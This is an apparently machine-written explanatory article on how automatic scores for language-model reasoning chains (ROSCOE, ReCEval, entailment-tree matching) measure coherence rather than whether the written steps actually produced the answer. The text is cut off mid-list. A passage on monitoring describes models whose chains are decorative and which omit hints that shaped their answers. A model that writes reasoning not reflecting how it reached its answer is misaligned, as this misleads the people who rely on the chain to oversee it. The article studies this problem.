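# Why Quality Scores for Reasoning Chains Measure Coherence Rather Than Causal Fidelity

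## Two questions to ask of a reasoning chain

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. When asked a question, it often writes out a series of steps before or alongside its answer. These steps are its reasoning chain, which many researchers call a "chain of thought". Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers first elicited such chains mainly to raise accuracy on arithmetic and other multi-step problems. But the chains read like a record of how the model worked, and people soon treated them as explanations too.

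*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the material into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is everything the model receives, including any evidence that a search has added to the question. The trace is the reasoning chain. To score it, an evaluator usually has to split it into steps, often by a crude rule such as one step per sentence or paragraph. The size of the steps then depends on the writing habits the model learned in training. In a simple example from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the query is the sum of 625126 and 542611, the trace is a digit-by-digit addition, and the answer is 1167737.

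An entailment tree is a reasoning chain drawn as a tree. Its leaves are facts, its inner nodes are intermediate conclusions, and its root states the answer. Every node above the leaves should follow from the nodes directly beneath it. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) used trained annotators to build 1,840 such trees for grade-school science questions, at about twenty minutes a tree. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. They then trained models to write such trees, giving each model a root that already contained the correct answer. A tree written this way can justify the answer but cannot be a record of how the model found it.

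The running example is a small tree with three facts: a nail is made of iron, iron is a metal, and metals conduct electricity.

- A nail is made of iron, and iron is a metal; therefore the nail is made of metal.
- The nail is made of metal, and metals conduct electricity; therefore the nail conducts electricity.

Imagine two models that receive these facts, are asked whether the nail conducts electricity, and write identical outputs. The deriving model works out that the nail is metal and uses that conclusion to reach its answer. The recalling model saw nails in so many descriptions of electric circuits during training that the question alone is enough to make it answer "yes". It writes the steps because it was trained to show them.

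The first question is whether the chain is a good argument for the answer. This is a question about coherence, which here means how well the text meets the standards of an argument, with valid steps, no contradictions, and relevant and complete content. (Lee and Hockenmaier use "coherence" more narrowly, for whether earlier steps supply what a later step presupposes.) The second question is whether the model reached its answer through the chain. This is a question about causal fidelity, the degree to which the steps as written produced the answer. The two nail models do equally well on coherence, but only the deriving model has causal fidelity.

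Most automatic scores measure some part of coherence, such as step validity or informativeness. A step is valid if it follows from the question, the given facts and the earlier steps, and it is informative to the extent that it helps a reader or a scoring model reach the answer. The generator is the model that wrote the chain and answer, and the scorer is the model that rates them. A text-only score uses the question, chain and answer without running the generator again, so it must be the same for the two nail models.

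A model can also rely on a chain that is a bad argument. Suppose that someone changes a step to "iron is not a metal" and the deriving model then concludes that the nail does not conduct. The model used the chain even though the changed step is false. A correct answer does not show that a chain is valid either, since a model can make mistakes in its steps and still reach the right result. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which the share of invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics.

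### Plausible and faithful explanations

The distinction predates the current interest in reasoning chains. In the opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They were writing about language-processing systems in general, and their example was a system with an added component that learns from examples of human explanations to write a justification for each decision. This training makes the justifications plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

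They thought it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example was a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome, worse than an explanation that nobody finds convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning; if they could, they would not need the explanation. Good agreement between a chain score and human ratings is therefore evidence about plausibility, and probably about coherence, but not about causal fidelity.

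An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights words presented as the basis for its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the decisions with sensible-looking highlights and perform better as a result, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model made its decision.

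Plausibility and coherence are closely related, but plausibility depends on the reader. A hurried reader may be convinced by a fluent chain with an arithmetic slip in the middle, even though the slip makes the chain less coherent.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and inputs. Causal fidelity is also a matter of degree, since a model's answer might depend on two steps in its chain and not on the other five.

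### Two routes from question to answer

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation with three variables: the instruction (the question and whatever comes with it), the reasoning chain, and the answer. One route runs from the instruction through the chain to the answer. The other is a shortcut directly from the instruction to the answer. The deriving model takes the route through the chain, and the recalling model takes the shortcut.

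Write *z* for the question, *x* for the chain and *y* for the answer. An ordinary language model produces the chain with probability p(x | z) and then the answer with probability p(y | z, x). The second expression contains *z* as well as *x*, so the question can still influence the answer after the chain is complete. Wang and colleagues define a process as faithful when

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x),

which means that once the chain is fixed, the question makes no further difference to the answer.

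An ordinary model can answer from the question without using the chain, because its attention mechanism, which lets one token draw on others, gives each answer token access to both. Training a model from the outset to answer from the chain alone creates a different problem, according to Wang and colleagues. Many chains can be valid for one question, but the training signal is usually the answer, so the model may learn to write degenerate chains that give the answer away. For example, a chain consisting only of "the nail conducts electricity" would satisfy the equation. The three-variable picture also treats the chain as one block, and an answer can depend on that block even when most of its steps have no effect on the answer.

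Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that combines extra training with a mask that stops answer tokens from attending to the question. The answer still draws on the model's internal states at the chain's positions, and because the model formed those states while it could see the question, they could in principle carry a recalled answer. Wang and colleagues count any such influence as passing through the chain, and they change the visible text to test whether the words themselves support the answer. Testing for causal fidelity requires this further step because it concerns the steps as written.

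Bao and colleagues had earlier identified the possible combinations of arrows. In a "causal chain", the question affects the answer only through the steps. In a "common cause", the question produces both the steps and the answer, and the steps have no effect on the answer; this is the recalling model's structure. In "full connection", the question affects the answer both directly and through the steps. In "isolation", neither the instruction nor the chain affects the answer. They used "reasoning" only for a model that derives its answer from the steps, and "explaining" for one that writes steps to fit an answer it was already likely to give.

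To find out which structure applied, they used interventions, in which they deliberately changed the chain or the instruction and checked whether the answer changed. GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, behaved quite differently on two kinds of arithmetic.

| What Bao and colleagues changed | Accuracy on long addition | Accuracy on school word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model's own chain) | 78.2% | 74.2% |
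| Replaced the chain with perfect steps | 76.8% | 100% |
| Replaced numbers in the chain with random ones | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| Kept the chain, suggested a wrong answer in the instruction | 22.8% | 74.6% |

On the word problems, the answer followed the chain whether the chain was right or wrong. On addition, the chain had little effect on the answer, but a misleading remark in the instruction had a large one. Bao and colleagues drew an arrow only where a significance test detected an effect, so a missing arrow means that any effect was too small to detect. The accuracies are a poor guide to current models, but the finding that a single model can have different causal structures on different tasks still applies. Evidence about a model's chains on one task therefore does not justify trusting them on another.

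Models that write proofs can also take the shortcut. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, tested one that wrote a proof and then answered true or false. It scored 65.4% with all the information it needed, and still scored 61.2% when they withheld the facts and left only the general rules, which made a valid proof impossible. They also inspected trees from the kind of model that Dalvi and colleagues had trained, and found that it often "cheated" by reaching a final conclusion that helped answer the question but did not follow from the statements cited for it. Creswell and Shanahan's alternative splits each step between a model that selects statements and another that draws a conclusion from them without seeing the question. Without the facts, this system mostly answered "Unknown".

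More recently, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested several fairly small models whose internals can be inspected. They overwrote each model's internal states at the chain's positions with states from a run that had no chain, then measured how much less probable the answer became, compared with overwriting the same number of positions elsewhere. For some models the difference was close to zero, even though the chains read plausibly. They caution that a zero at one layer does not prove that the model bypassed the chain, because it may have read the chain at an earlier layer and moved the information to other positions.

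### What papers mean by "faithful" and "causal"

The literature uses "faithfulness" in several largely unrelated senses. Lee and Hockenmaier found that it most often means logical consistency with the query or with earlier steps, which is a matter of coherence. Other work uses it to mean accuracy about the model's internal reasoning. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses it as the name of a score for how closely the steps match the source text. Creswell and Shanahan called a system faithful when its computations mirror the definition of logical validity. That is a standard for how the system is built, but Lee and Hockenmaier's survey lists Creswell and Shanahan's paper under logical consistency.

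The word "causal" is also ambiguous. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, use "causality" to mean that a step follows logically from the steps before it, whereas Bao and colleagues mean that changing the chain changes the answer. It helps to know how researchers obtained two scores before comparing them. A score obtained only by examining the text measures coherence, whatever it is called.

### Relying on a chain to check a model

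Coherence is enough for some purposes. A teacher who wants a clear explanation of why nails conduct can use the recalling model's chain. But coherence is not enough when someone uses the chain as evidence about the model, for example to decide whether to trust its next answer or to detect when it is acting for a bad reason. If both nail models are told that this particular nail is plastic, the deriving model will change its answer, but the recalling model may well keep saying yes. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their earlier chains.

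Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often this sort of gap arises. They planted an error in one step of a chain that had led to a correct answer, cut off everything after it, and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of error differed between the arithmetic and the rest, so they also ran comparisons that matched it. Verbal errors in school arithmetic still led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task did so 64.5% of the time. Steps in the easy problems were largely decorative, meaning they read as useful but had little or no effect on the answer.

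Jia and Mu argue that a model ignores its written reasoning on easy tasks, so the chain gives a monitor no useful information, while on hard tasks the model follows a corrupted step and the error spreads before the monitor can act. The claim about easy tasks seems too strong. A model that overrides a planted mistake may still have used its own correct steps, and a chain can contain useful clues even if it didn't produce the answer. But a monitor cannot assume that the visible steps produced the answer, especially on problems that are easy for the model.

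A chain with high causal fidelity can still omit things that influenced the answer. Jia and Mu limit their claim to the link from chain to answer, and leave open whether the chain reflects the computation that produced the chain. They cite earlier work in which reasoning models that relied on hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time. A hint can shape the steps that produce the answer without appearing in the text.

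## Scoring steps for validity and informativeness

Before 2022, researchers mostly judged a model's reasoning by whether its answer was correct, or compared the chain with one that a person had written. Human-written chains are expensive, and one question can have several good chains. Golovneva and colleagues built ROSCOE, a set of 18 scores, most of which need only the question and the chain. *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) treated a chain as an informal proof and scored it for correctness, meaning step validity, and for informativeness.

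These two projects established the practice of scoring a chain step by step. Many researchers have since begun using language models as judges, but recent papers still reuse ReCEval's way of measuring informativeness.

### Matching steps to the source text

ROSCOE starts with a source text, which is the problem and the question split into sentences, and a chain split into steps. A sentence encoder turns each sentence and each step into a vector, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine of two vectors measures how closely they point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. For each step, ROSCOE finds the source sentence with the highest cosine and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

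alignment of a step = (1 + highest cosine) / 2

Here are some cosines for the nail chain. All the scores for this chain are invented.

| Source sentence | Step 1 (the nail is made of metal) | Step 2 (the nail conducts electricity) |
|---|---|---|
| A nail is made of iron. | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Iron is a metal. | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Metals conduct electricity. | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Does the nail conduct electricity? | 0.50 | 0.84 |

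Step 1 is closest to the first fact, so its alignment is (1 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.90. Step 2 is closest to the question, with an alignment of 0.92. ROSCOE's Faithfulness-Step score is the mean alignment over all steps, here 0.91.

Faithfulness-Step measures grounding, or how close the steps stay to the source text. A high cosine means that two texts are about similar things, but one may not follow from the other. In the example, step 2 has high alignment because it resembles the question, and a step that only restated the question would score at least as well. The rescaling also inflates the scores of weak steps, since a step with a cosine of zero to every source sentence still gets 0.5.

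Info-Step adds a comparison in the other direction. For each source sentence, ROSCOE finds the closest step and computes the alignment in the same way. The four sentences get 0.90, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.92, with a mean of about 0.89. Info-Step averages this mean with Faithfulness-Step, which gives about 0.90. The score falls when a chain leaves out facts from the problem, even irrelevant ones that it is right to ignore, such as the length of the nail.

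Other ROSCOE scores use the same vectors to find repeated steps, or use separate models to rate grammar and how predictable the wording is. Seven of the 18 scores, including the one for missing steps, need a human-written chain for comparison.

### Contradiction and entailment

For logical errors, ROSCOE uses a natural language inference (NLI) model. This is a classifier that takes two texts and gives probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral to it. The Self-Consistency score is

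1 − the highest probability of contradiction between any two steps.

If the NLI model gives a 0.03 probability that the two nail steps contradict each other, the score is 0.97. If step 2 instead began "the nail is not made of metal", the probability might be 0.95 and the score 0.05. Golovneva and colleagues used the highest probability because they thought a contradiction anywhere in a chain makes the whole argument fail. A related score compares each step with each source sentence in the same way.

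A chain can avoid contradiction without proving anything. "Nails come in many lengths" is consistent with the rest of the example but doesn't support the conclusion. ReCEval therefore also tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

To run that test, Prasad and colleagues first split each step into content units, each roughly one claim. They did this with a model that labels who does what in a sentence, then used simple rules to separate premises from conclusions. The conclusion is usually the last unit, but a unit that follows "because" or "since" counts as a premise. Step 1 of the nail chain has two premises, "a nail is made of iron" and "iron is a metal", and the conclusion "the nail is made of metal".

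The first validity score is the probability, according to an NLI model, that the premises in a step entail its conclusion. Suppose this is 0.96 for step 1 and 0.94 for step 2. The test is strict, because a conclusion that is only compatible with its premises gets a low score. This helps catch invented claims, but it also lowers the score of ordinary informal reasoning. For example, "The nail is made of iron, so it conducts electricity" is reasonable, but it leaves out two premises.

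Prasad and colleagues added a more forgiving version, which measures how much the premises help a scoring model produce the conclusion. It is based on the same measure they use for informativeness, explained below.

The remaining validity score measures whether a step contradicts the source text or earlier steps. ReCEval estimates the probability that the step's conclusion contradicts each source sentence and each earlier conclusion, then subtracts the highest probability from 1. The highest probabilities for the two nail steps are 0.02 and 0.03, so the steps score 0.98 and 0.97.

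These scores work best when the text states everything that a step depends on. If a step relies on unstated knowledge, its score depends on what knowledge the scoring models contain. Prasad and colleagues accept that their scores may not suit reasoning that uses a lot of unstated knowledge.

### Measuring informativeness in bits

A valid step can still be useless. To measure usefulness, ReCEval takes a measure called V-information from Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021). *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* uses it to measure how hard a dataset is for a given kind of model.

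V-information counts only the information that a chosen family of models, V, can use. The motivating example is an encrypted film review. In classical information theory, encrypting the review does not change how much information it contains about whether the reviewer liked the film, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the encrypted review is nearly useless to an ordinary language model.

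To define it, let X be the text and Y the label that a model has to predict. H(Y) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p(y) that any model in the family can reach without seeing the text, where p(y) is the probability it gives to the correct label. H(Y | X) is the lowest average when the model does see the text. V-information is the difference:

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues train one model with the text and another with a blank in its place, then compare them on held-out examples. For a single example, the same comparison gives pointwise V-information, or PVI:

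PVI(x → y) = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | blank)

PVI is measured in bits, and a value of one bit means that the text doubled the probability of the label. The average over a dataset cannot be negative, but the PVI of a single example is negative when the text makes the model less confident in the listed label. In a dataset of grammatical judgements, for instance, "Cynthia chewed." is marked as unacceptable and has a PVI of about −3.5 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the examples with the lowest values were mislabelled.

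PVI depends on the models and their training data as well as on the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared values from different models for the same examples. The correlations were above 0.80 on a large entailment dataset but only 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar dataset. They also point out that "That was great!" would probably have different values in restaurant reviews and film reviews.

ReCEval applies PVI to one step at a time, taking the earlier steps as given:

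gain from step i = log₂ p(answer | steps up to i) − log₂ p(answer | steps before i)

For the nail chain, suppose the scorer gives these probabilities:

| Steps the scorer has received | Probability of "the nail conducts electricity" | Gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | |
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 1 bit |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 2 bits |
| Steps 1 and 2, then "nails come in many lengths" | 0.7 | −0.2 bits |

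Step 2 multiplies the answer's probability by four, so its gain is log₂ 4 = 2. The remark about lengths makes the answer slightly less likely, so its gain is negative.

Gains add across steps, so the first two steps together gain 3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 0.8 / 0.1. How much of that total each step gets depends on their order. If the chain opened with "the nail conducts electricity" and then gave the same derivation, most of the gain would be credited to the opening and little to the derivation.

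Several details of how Prasad and colleagues ran the calculation affect what the number means:

- The probabilities come from T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters that they fine-tuned on human-written chains from each dataset. The generator has no part in the calculation.
- The target is the answer that the generator gave, even if it is wrong. A chain that argues smoothly towards a wrong answer can be highly informative by this measure.
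- The scorer receives the steps without the original question. For school arithmetic, the target is the question followed by the predicted answer.
- They average the log-probability over the tokens of the target. If the answer has five tokens and a step makes the whole answer four times as likely, the reported gain is 0.4 bits per token instead of 2 bits.
- In the final version, the scorer receives at most two earlier steps, because this detected uninformative steps a little better than supplying them all. A step that repeats a claim from much earlier in the chain can therefore look new.

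The averaging matters most for arithmetic, where the question's own words make up most of the target. A step that makes the right number much more likely may therefore barely change the average.

When no human-written chains exist for fine-tuning, Prasad and colleagues recommend a larger model without fine-tuning, such as LLaMA-7B. In their tests, LLaMA-7B detected uninformative steps slightly better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, and GPT-2 XL did clearly worse without fine-tuning. The same chain can get a different information gain from a different scoring model, so anyone who reports the value should name the model.

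### From step scores to a chain score

ReCEval gives a chain the score of its worst step. The nail chain gets separate scores of 0.94 for entailment, 0.97 for the absence of contradiction and 1 bit for information gain. Adding the sentence about nail lengths lowers the chain's information gain from 1 bit to −0.2 bits, although both original steps are as good as before.

Taking the minimum makes sense for a proof, which fails if any step fails, but it is harsher for informativeness. Prasad and colleagues found that every step had a positive gain in 72.7% of human-written chains from EntailmentBank, a collection of trees built by Dalvi and colleagues. The figure was between 35% and 39% for chains to which they had added a useless step, so the measure separates the two groups. But more than a quarter of the human-written chains contained a step with no gain or a negative one. Often a step that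 seems to add nothing prepares for the next one, and when Prasad and colleagues grouped consecutive steps in threes, 92.0% of the human-written chains had positive gains throughout.

A mean has the opposite weakness, since it can hide a single bad step. In a ten-step chain where nine steps have an alignment of 0.90 and one has 0.60, Faithfulness-Step is still 0.87. Finding the bad step requires looking at the individual step scores.

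The main scores use the following inputs and models:

| Score | Inputs | Model that supplies the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE Faithfulness-Step and Info-Step | Source text and steps | Sentence encoder |
| ROSCOE Self-Consistency | Steps only | NLI model |
| ReCEval entailment within a step | Premises and conclusion of one step | NLI model, after a separate model has split the step |
| ReCEval contradiction across steps | A conclusion, the source text and earlier conclusions | NLI model |
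| ReCEval information gain | A step, up to two earlier steps and the generator's answer | Fine-tuned T5-large |

### Testing the scores on planted errors

Both teams validated their scores by using Somers' D to check whether flawed chains scored lower than sound ones. Across all pairs of one sound chain and one flawed chain, D is the share in which the sound chain scores higher minus the share in which the flawed chain does. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0 means no association, and a negative value means that flawed chains tend to score higher.

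Suppose two sound chains score 0.9 and 0.6, and two flawed ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The sound chain scores higher in three of the four sound-flawed pairs and lower in one, so D is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

For the first kind of test, Golovneva and colleagues took human-written chains from six datasets and damaged half of them by repeating, removing, reordering or negating steps, or by inserting a step from another problem. In the mathematical datasets they also changed numbers and operations. On EntailmentBank, ROSCOE's best group of scores reached a Somers' D of 0.955, compared with 0.453 for the best older measure of text similarity.

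Two choices raise these figures. Each figure is the highest value over several kinds of error, so it describes the error that the scores detected best. Golovneva and colleagues had also fine-tuned the sentence encoder on similar damage, using separate examples from the same datasets, to place a source text near its correct chain and far from a damaged one. Ordinary encoders did almost as well on most datasets, but on a set of one-step arithmetic problems, the D of the alignment scores fell from 0.879 to 0.515 with one ordinary encoder and 0.198 with another.

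A high D does not provide a cut-off either, because D depends only on the order of the scores. Golovneva and colleagues considered a cut-off of about 0.95 on a score that compares the whole chain with the source text. It would detect repeated steps in EntailmentBank, but on another dataset it would flag almost every chain, including the undamaged ones. Users therefore need to calibrate the scores on examples from their own task.

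Prasad and colleagues noticed a shortcut in these tests. Human-written chains in EntailmentBank copy many of their facts word for word from the source text. Damaging a copied fact makes the chain less similar to the source, so a score can detect the damage without assessing the reasoning. They built a harder version of the tests by damaging only the intermediate conclusions, which do not appear in the source. They also took the invented claims from distracting sentences supplied with the same problem, so that the vocabulary would overlap.

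| Planted error in EntailmentBank | ROSCOE, original errors | ReCEval, original errors | ROSCOE, harder errors | ReCEval, harder errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (an invented or irrelevant claim) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Negation | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Swapped order | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Word-for-word repetition | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Prasad and colleagues present the hallucination result as an improvement from ROSCOE's 0.62 to ReCEval's 0.89. ReCEval scored 0.89 both on the original errors and after the shortcut was removed, while ROSCOE fell from 0.85 to 0.62. ReCEval is more robust here, but it led by only 0.04 on the original errors. On repetition, ROSCOE's simpler comparison of steps did better.

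Each ReCEval figure in the table is also the best of several variants, and no single variant achieves all of them. On the harder hallucinations, the PVI version of the validity score reached 0.89, the entailment version 0.71, and the contradiction check 0.45. On negation, however, the PVI version reached 0.14 and the contradiction check 0.88.

How steps are split into premises and conclusions also limits the entailment score. On a development set of the harder errors, its D for hallucinations was 0.71 with automatic splitting and 0.89 when Prasad and colleagues took the premises and conclusions from the original trees. Anyone scoring chains with long or untidy sentences should check the splits before trusting the scores.

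### Testing the scores against human labels

Planted errors are artificial, and each chain usually contains only one. For a more realistic test, Golovneva and colleagues asked five experts to label chains that language models had written for five datasets. The experts marked errors in each step and rated each whole chain from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for coherence. Each example took them about two and a half minutes on average. The team had first tried crowd workers but struggled to get accurate labels even when paying more than $30 an hour.

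Correlations with these labels were lower. ROSCOE's best results, again the highest for any error type, ranged from 0.535 to 0.824 across the five datasets. Some error types were very rare, which makes the correlations unstable. The experts found repetition in only two of the 200 labelled chains from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

Missing steps were the most common error in all five datasets and affected 109 of the 210 chains from one of them. Yet Golovneva and colleagues found that ROSCOE could not consistently detect a removed step without a human-written chain for comparison. Detecting a missing step is difficult for a text-only score because it has no copy of that step.

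Prasad and colleagues used the same labels for GSM8K. ReCEval's best Somers' D for overall quality was 0.36, compared with 0.28 for ROSCOE. For a rating from 1 to 5, Somers' D is calculated from pairs of chains with different ratings. If no scores are tied, 0.36 means that ReCEval ranks 68% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On a dataset of questions about short passages, the quality figures were 0.22 for ReCEval and 0.20 for ROSCOE.

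Part of the drop from 0.89 to 0.36 comes from the change of target, because detecting one known type of damage is easier than predicting a rating that reflects several kinds of error. The rating depends partly on whether the response answers the question, which a tidy chain can fail to do. ReCEval is also weak on arithmetic errors, where its best result was 0.32, below ROSCOE's 0.44. Prasad and colleagues suggest checking arithmetic with a calculator instead.

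*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) later reported less favourable results for both ROSCOE and ReCEval. Nandi et al. collected chains that five more recent open models had produced while assessing 8,600 factual claims, then damaged the chains to varying degrees in ways meant to resemble realistic lapses. Somers' D was roughly 0.10 to 0.14 for ROSCOE's best groups of scores and below 0.05 for ReCEval. On human judgements from four other datasets, ReCEval reached 0.26 on one and stayed close to zero on the rest, including GSM8K.

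Nandi and colleagues were introducing a rival score and designed the damage to the chains themselves, so their tests may favour it. Even so, it reached only 0.24 to 0.29 on the damaged chains. Their GSM8K figure may also not be directly comparable with the earlier 0.36. The safest conclusion is that validating these scores on one dataset and one style of chain is weak evidence that they will work on another, and that anyone using them on new material should first check them against a sample of human labels.

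All these tests concern coherence, since none of the labels records whether the generator used a step.

### Choosing among sampled chains

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether their scores could raise a model's accuracy. They had the 11-billion-parameter FLAN T5-XXL write 20 different chains for each GSM8K problem. They ranked the chains on each score, added up the ranks and kept the chain with the best total.

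| How they chose the chain | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| One chain, always taking the most probable next token | 17.3% |
| Best of 20 by ROSCOE's logical scores | 19.0% |
| Best of 20 by ReCEval informativeness | 18.7% |
| Best of 20 by ReCEval correctness | 19.6% |
| Best of 20 by both ReCEval properties | 20.5% |

The improvement of 3.2 percentage points suggests that chains with good scores are somewhat more likely to end in the right answer, and that each property adds something the other does not. The method's usefulness is harder to judge. Prasad and colleagues gave no accuracy for a chain picked at random from the 20, so we cannot cleanly separate the effect of the scores from the effect of sampling. They also did not compare their method with taking the most common answer among the 20, which needs no scorer. (This technique is called self-consistency, but is unrelated to the ROSCOE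 score of the same name.) The accuracies are very low by current standards, and a stronger model would leave less room for improvement.

The result does not show that the model used its chains. A model might write a clean justification when it already has the right answer and a muddled one when it is guessing. Picking the cleanest chain would then raise accuracy even if no chain affected its answer.

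Prasad and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that a chain "may not faithfully reflect the internal reasoning process of the model", and they leave this as an open question. Golovneva and colleagues had raised a similar concern at the start of their paper, writing that nobody knew how often a model's stated steps support its final prediction.

### Where the scores are used now

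ROSCOE has worked poorly as a general tool in later testing. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) applied it to chatbot responses to mathematical and logical questions. They found the scores noisy, dependent on a step-by-step format and very sensitive to writing style, and relied mainly on language-model judges instead.

Information gain has lasted better, partly because it needs only a model that can assign probabilities to an answer. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) uses it to compare models' reasoning, including on medical questions. It measures the gain from a step as the drop in the correct answer's perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. The chain's score is the average gain over its steps. Because the target is the correct answer, a chain that leads convincingly to a wrong answer should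 score badly here, even though it is informative in ReCEval's sense.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes information gain part of training. The method penalises steps that make little progress towards a target answer, to shorten chains without losing accuracy. Before this training, a large fraction of the model's steps had a gain close to zero or negative. Afterwards, the distribution moved towards positive values. This is good for efficiency, but it makes the gain less useful as an independent check, because the model was trained to write steps that raise it. The paper also warns that shorter chains may be harder to inspect if they compress important steps.

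*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the idea to models that reason about audio recordings. It uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to measure how the perplexity of the correct answer changes as each part of the reasoning is added. It then converts each change to a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no change. The paper traces the design to ROSCOE, although ROSCOE's informativeness scores compare vectors and the use of answer probabilities is closer to ReCEval. It calls the result "Reasoning Step Causality", but the score measures only how each part affects the small model's prediction and doesn't involve the audio model that wrote the reasoning.

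## Scoring an entailment tree against a reference tree

EntailmentBank (Dalvi et al.) provides a human-written reference tree for every question. A program can align a generated tree with the reference and count the facts, groupings and conclusions that match. This count measures agreement with one person's argument for an answer that person already knew, although it looks more objective than a score based on a model's probabilities.

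### The correct answer is in the input

The questions come from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Three trained students built the trees, mostly from a corpus of science facts, and a second student reviewed each step. They accepted a step if "a person would typically infer" its conclusion from the statements beneath it, a looser standard than logical validity. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the largest have 17.

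Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks. In all of them, the model receives the question, the correct answer and a hypothesis, which restates the question and answer as one sentence. For the nail question the hypothesis would be "the nail conducts electricity", and the model has to write a tree with that sentence as its root. The tasks differ in the facts they supply:

- Task 1 gives the model exactly the leaves of the reference tree.
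- Task 2 adds 15 to 20 irrelevant facts.
- Task 3 gives it a whole corpus. In the original system, a search component picks 25 sentences, using the question and its correct answer as the query.

Even a perfect tree only justifies an answer taken from ARC's answer key, because no model chose between the options. *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset as one for "post-hoc tree reconstruction".

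A generator trained this way will also generate proofs of wrong answers. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) reports that an early version of its model generated a proof for each hypothesis made from a wrong answer option. In the paper's example, a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the second premise is false.

Having the hypothesis in the input also affects individual steps. In one tree that Dalvi and colleagues examined, the model wrote the hypothesis as an intermediate conclusion and then concluded it again at the root. More generally, *RLET* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that writes the whole tree in one pass has access to all of the input at every step, so a conclusion may draw on sentences that the tree does not list as its premises. Dalvi and colleagues attributed 47% of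 the faulty steps in their sample to this.

Several later generators kept the same arrangement. *METGEN* (2022), for example, searches for steps until it has proved the given hypothesis or reached a maximum depth. *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) is an exception. Its model builds a tree for a question whose answer is still unknown and puts the placeholder "answer" at the root.

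In *ARCHE* (2025), a language model turns the introduction of a scientific paper into a tree of inferences. An automatic check then looks for structural and logical faults, and the model revises any tree that fails. *ARCHE* compares models by how often their first attempt needs revision. This measures coherence, and the reasoning in the tree comes from the scientific paper, so a low revision rate is no evidence about how the model reaches its own answers.

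### Aligning and comparing the trees

Intermediate conclusions are new sentences, so the scoring program first has to work out which generated conclusion corresponds to which reference conclusion. Dalvi and colleagues do this by looking at the leaves. For each intermediate conclusion, the program collects all the facts beneath it in the tree. It then compares two sets of facts by their Jaccard similarity:

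Jaccard similarity = number of facts in both sets / number of facts in either set

The program aligns each generated conclusion with the most similar reference conclusion, taking the first if there is a tie. If a generated conclusion shares no facts with any reference conclusion, the program pairs it with a blank.

After alignment, it calculates F1 scores for three parts of the tree. F1 combines precision, the share of generated items that match the reference, with recall, the share of reference items that the generated tree contains:

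F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

- **Leaves:** whether the tree uses the same facts as the reference.
- **Steps:** whether it groups them in the same way. A step counts only if its premises are exactly those of the aligned reference step.
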